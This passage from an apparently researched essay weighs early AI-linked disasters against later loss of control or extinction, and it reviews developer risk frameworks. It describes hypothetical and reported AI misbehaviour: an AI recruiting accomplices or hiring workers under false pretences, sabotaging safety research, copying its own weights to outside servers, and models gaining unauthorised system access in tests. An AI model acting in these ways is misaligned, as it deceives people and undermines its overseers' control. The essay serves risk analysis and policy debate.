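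In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation.

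### Could the same skill recruit people to do harm?

The experiments did not test whether AI could persuade people to help with a killing. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is legal, cheap and admired, whereas helping with a killing could send people to prison, and nearly everyone believes it is wrong. An average shift of 13 points on a policy question is very little evidence about whether anyone would take that step. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid for their time, while a stranger could ignore a persuasive message from an AI.

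However, an AI could recruit accomplices without being able to persuade the average person. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in 100,000 would agree to help with a serious crime after a long conversation. An AI that talked to a million people would find ten of them, but the other 999,990 could report it. It would do better to look for people who were already angry or deluded and talk to them for months. The lawsuits describe relationships that lasted months, but the typical conversation in the policy experiments lasted 14 minutes, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations are more persuasive.

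An AI may also not need to persuade people. It could hire a laboratory worker under false pretences, so the worker would not have to agree to any harm, and if it needed builders and technicians during a takeover, it could pay most of them.

### One decision at a time

The systems in this section did not need to copy themselves, escape or control a machine to contribute to deaths, so AI can do this long before it is autonomous, let alone physically independent. But the chatbot cases each involve one death or a few. Even if chatbots doubled the world's suicide rate, it would take almost 14 years to add ten million deaths, and those deaths would not be a single event.

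The number of deaths a bad decision can cause depends on the power of the person who makes it. An isolated gunman allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, while commanders with a list of targets can kill thousands. The leader of a nuclear-armed state could kill millions, and might consult an AI that agrees too readily. The *Science* experiments give some reason to worry about this, because sycophantic answers made people surer of themselves and less willing to settle a dispute. But such a leader also hears from generals, diplomats and allies, any of whom can object.

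## Does an earlier, smaller harm matter more than a later, larger one?

An engineered pandemic might kill millions while AI still depends on human workers, and an independent AI might kill everyone decades later. Governments and AI companies have limited money and staff, so they have to decide how to divide them between the two dangers. One way to test the dominance claim, that most of the long-run risk comes after independence, is to compare the expected deaths from each event (its probability times the number of people it would kill).

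### How the worst early disasters change the ranking

The probabilities in this calculation are invented. A 10 per cent chance of an early disaster that kills ten million people amounts to one million expected deaths, the same as a 0.0125 per cent (one in 8,000) chance of losing all eight billion people. If the early disaster would kill a billion people instead, its expected deaths rise to 100 million, and extinction would need a probability of 1.25 per cent to match it. Somebody who puts the chance of later extinction at 1 per cent should therefore rank it far above the smaller early disaster and slightly below the larger one.

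A real pandemic could be any of several sizes. The table gives each size its own invented probability.

| Deaths in the early disaster | Chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 2% | 2 million |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 5 million |
| 8 billion | 0.05% | 4 million |

The two largest disasters have a combined chance of 0.55 per cent but account for 9 million of the 12 million expected deaths. Later extinction would need a probability of 0.15 per cent to match the expected deaths in the whole table, but only 0.0375 per cent to match those in the first two rows. Whether early disasters or later extinction ranks higher therefore depends heavily on the rarest and worst early disasters, and the surveys of pandemic risk did not include separate questions about these.

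### A probability nobody can measure

The calculation also needs a probability for later extinction, and experts disagree widely about it. Axios lists estimates of 99.99 per cent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who calls all such figures wild guesses. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks the danger is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give these estimates mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so the numbers can't be used directly in the calculation.

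Uncertainty doesn't make the later risk negligible. Suppose someone thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent, or about 400 million expected deaths, almost all of them from the 10 per cent possibility.

The same arithmetic could make any story look important if it is frightening enough. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every finite harm. This is a good objection to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but it is weaker against the calculation above, which counts extinction as eight billion deaths and can rank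 it below a smaller disaster.

### Do people who haven't been born count?

Counting eight billion deaths may greatly understate the harm of extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity (leaving 80 million people alive at today's population) and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild a civilisation that might last for a very long time. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

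How much this matters depends on discounting, which means giving events less weight the further off they are. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that number stayed the same for ever and each year's births counted for 1 per cent less than the previous year's, all future births together would count as about 13 billion (130 million divided by 0.01). The table counts a person who is never born as a loss equal to a death, and assumes that births would soon return to normal after the early disaster.

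| Yearly discount | What extinction would cost | Chance of extinction that matches a 10% chance of one billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Future people don't count | 8 billion | 1.25% |
| 3% | 12 billion | 0.8% |
| 1% | 21 billion | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 138 billion | 0.07% |

Economists usually discount future money partly because they expect people to be richer, but this is no reason to care less about a future death. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, one death today would count for as much as 19 deaths a century from now. A better reason for discounting future deaths is that something else might end humanity first, so the people who would have died might never exist. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1 per cent for this reason in his 2006 review of climate change.

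Some philosophers reject an earlier step in the calculation. They argue that failing to be born harms nobody, because there is no one to suffer the loss. On that view, the first row is about right, and a pandemic that kills a billion people could easily matter more than a small chance of extinction.

Parfit's argument is a reason to give extra weight to irreversible harm, whether it comes early or late. An early pandemic would be as bad as extinction if the survivors never recovered, and a permanent loss of human control could ruin the future without killing anyone.

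### What could people do about each danger now?

The larger danger isn't necessarily the better one to work on. If spending a billion dollars cut the risk of the ten-million-death disaster by a tenth, it would save 100,000 lives on average. A 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the same money would save as many lives if it cut that risk by only one part in 800. But nobody knows whether today's research would reduce the danger from a future AI at all, whereas people already know how to stockpile masks and screen DNA orders.

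Richards and colleagues think most of that work can wait, because each step towards physical independence would be a visible "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) likewise argues that there is plenty of time, partly because its author saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing even technician-level AI research.

That evidence has changed. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but wrote that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that it had. The checkpoints are more convincing as a warning of extinction than of lost control, because AI could gain lasting power while people still ran the mines. People might no longer be able to intervene by the time AI reached the later checkpoints.

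### How an early disaster could change the later danger

Adding up early and late deaths separately assumes that they are independent. Suppose that later extinction has a 2 per cent chance, and that the disaster that kills ten million people would double it. Because the disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening, it would add 16 million expected deaths from extinction to the one million expected from the disaster itself. If the disaster instead frightened governments into precautions that halved the chance of extinction, it would reduce expected deaths from extinction by 8 million. In both cases, the change in expected deaths from extinction is larger than the disaster's own expected toll.

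Disasters sometimes lead to precautions, but often slowly. Members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on pandemics in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 began to spread. The United States took no part because it had decided to leave the organisation.

A warning can also prompt precautions without anyone dying. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response, which included halting outside hacking tests of its models and pausing its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

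A large disaster could also leave governments too weak or too busy to supervise AI. Chin notes that researchers often neglect such second-order effects and gives the example of mass unemployment leading to political instability. A pandemic would make robots more attractive to employers, since robots don't infect one another, but it could also kill chip engineers and cut off the supply of robot parts. It is therefore uncertain whether a pandemic would bring physical independence closer or delay it.

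An AI could make a later catastrophe more likely without doing any visible harm at the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives priority to sabotage inside AI companies and other powerful organisations, such as an AI altering the results of safety research. It estimates the importance of such sabotage by its expected harm. If sabotage made a global catastrophe 50 per cent more likely, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe.

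The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. Each harm makes society less able to cope with the next, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

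If Kasirzadeh is right, some of today's smaller harms belong in the estimate of existential risk, and reducing them would help prevent the largest losses. But societies recover between shocks. Hospitals restore their files and governments pass new laws, so smaller harms would lead to the largest losses only if they built up faster than people could repair them. There is no good measure of whether this is happening.

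### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards and colleagues, who include a Google vice-president, object to that ranking. They accept that AI could be involved in millions of deaths, for example if a country let a flawed system launch nuclear weapons, so they agree with much of the timing claim. But they think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is too unlikely to deserve the same priority as surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI.

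People who worry about extinction often reply that they want action on present harms too. Richards and colleagues answer that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. People also copy one another's concerns, so a dramatic danger can crowd out the rest. The argument's weak point is its assumption that total attention to AI is fixed. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that fear of a superintelligence can draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general.

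Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested how warnings of AI catastrophe affect public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

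This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who must divide a fixed budget or timetable, and reading a few headlines is different from following years of public debate. American states have pursued both concerns. California passed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025, and eight states sued OpenAI a year later over the safety of ChatGPT's users. Nobody knows how much more they would have done about present harms if no one had mentioned extinction.

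### What do developers put first?

Anthropic's February report chooses its priorities mainly by expected harm. It also considers whether AI adds something new to the danger, whether similar attacks have done much damage in the past and how much warning people would get. It names four priorities and estimates the current risk from each:

- sabotage by AI models: very low but not negligible;
- automated research that speeds up AI or other powerful technologies: very low;
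- known kinds of chemical or biological weapon: very low but not negligible;
- new kinds of chemical or biological weapon: low, but with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic's August report covered the same subjects under three headings, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. By then, the company was less sure of its conclusions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report as saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" for one unreleased model.

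Self-replication is not one of these priorities. The February report lists it as one of eight ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, and says that if a Claude model copied its weights to an outside server, the potential for irreversible harm would be lower than with most of the others. It suggests that the benefit of catching Claude in the attempt arguably outweighs the damage if it succeeded. That benefit depends on Anthropic noticing the attempt, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to act on its own agents' behaviour. The report also acknowledges that criminals might find an escaped copy easier to steal, even if the AI achieved nothing by itself.

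### What happened to the replication thresholds?

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, gave replication much more importance. A model that could replicate autonomously in laboratory tests would have required stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company also promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea behind these policies, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safety before they reached a threshold.

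Air and colleagues date the removal of Anthropic's replication threshold to 2026, but the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the main change came in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically trigger stricter safeguards, as the threshold would have. Anthropic explained that it had adopted the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and now believed that replication at that level did not justify those safeguards.

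A commenter on *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the 2024 policy covered people stealing a model's weights but no longer covered a model taking its own. The version in force from July 2026 has four thresholds, which match the four priorities in the February report, and includes neither the replication threshold nor the checkpoint. But Anthropic still examines the danger. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a section on self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside computer.

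OpenAI made a similar decision for a different reason. Under its framework, it closely tracks a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualify. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, puts autonomous replication and adaptation in a separate research category for abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet these criteria. OpenAI was still working on how the harm might happen and how to test for it.

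Anthropic thinks replication at the level it first chose is not dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards, while OpenAI thinks nobody yet understands or measures the danger well enough. The 2026 experiments weaken OpenAI's reason more than Anthropic's, because they showed how to measure replication but not that copies would do great harm. Other researchers still test replication as a major risk in its own right. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, added a test in which a model has to replicate with limited resources.

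OpenAI might also address a replicating model as a loss-of-control risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* assesses this risk and defines it to include models that people cannot reliably shut down.

### Measures that serve both concerns

People don't always have to choose between early and late dangers, because several precautions reduce both.

| Measure | Effect while AI depends on people | Effect on later loss of control or extinction |
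|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Makes it harder for criminals to run a stolen model without safeguards | Makes it harder for a misaligned AI to escape |
| Monitoring agents inside AI companies | Can catch attacks like the one on Hugging Face | Can catch sabotage of safety research |
| Keeping AI out of nuclear command | Prevents a launch caused by a software error | Denies a hostile AI the weapons |
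| Training staff to run essential services by hand | Reduces deaths in a long failure | Lets people switch AI off without losing water or power |
| Screening DNA orders | Obstructs attackers who need a supplier | Does little against an AI with its own laboratories |
| Protecting distressed chatbot users | Prevents individual deaths | Little direct effect |
| Counting the workers AI still needs | Little direct effect | Shows how close AI is to independence |

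Some measures reduce one danger but make something else worse. Letting AI repair software automatically could prevent deadly cyberattacks, but it would make people more dependent on AI and give it more access to essential systems. Restricting open-weight models would make it harder for terrorists to remove safeguards and for a rogue AI to run copies on stolen computers, but Richards and colleagues warn that restrictions could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. A few companies would then control the most capable systems, which could make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power.
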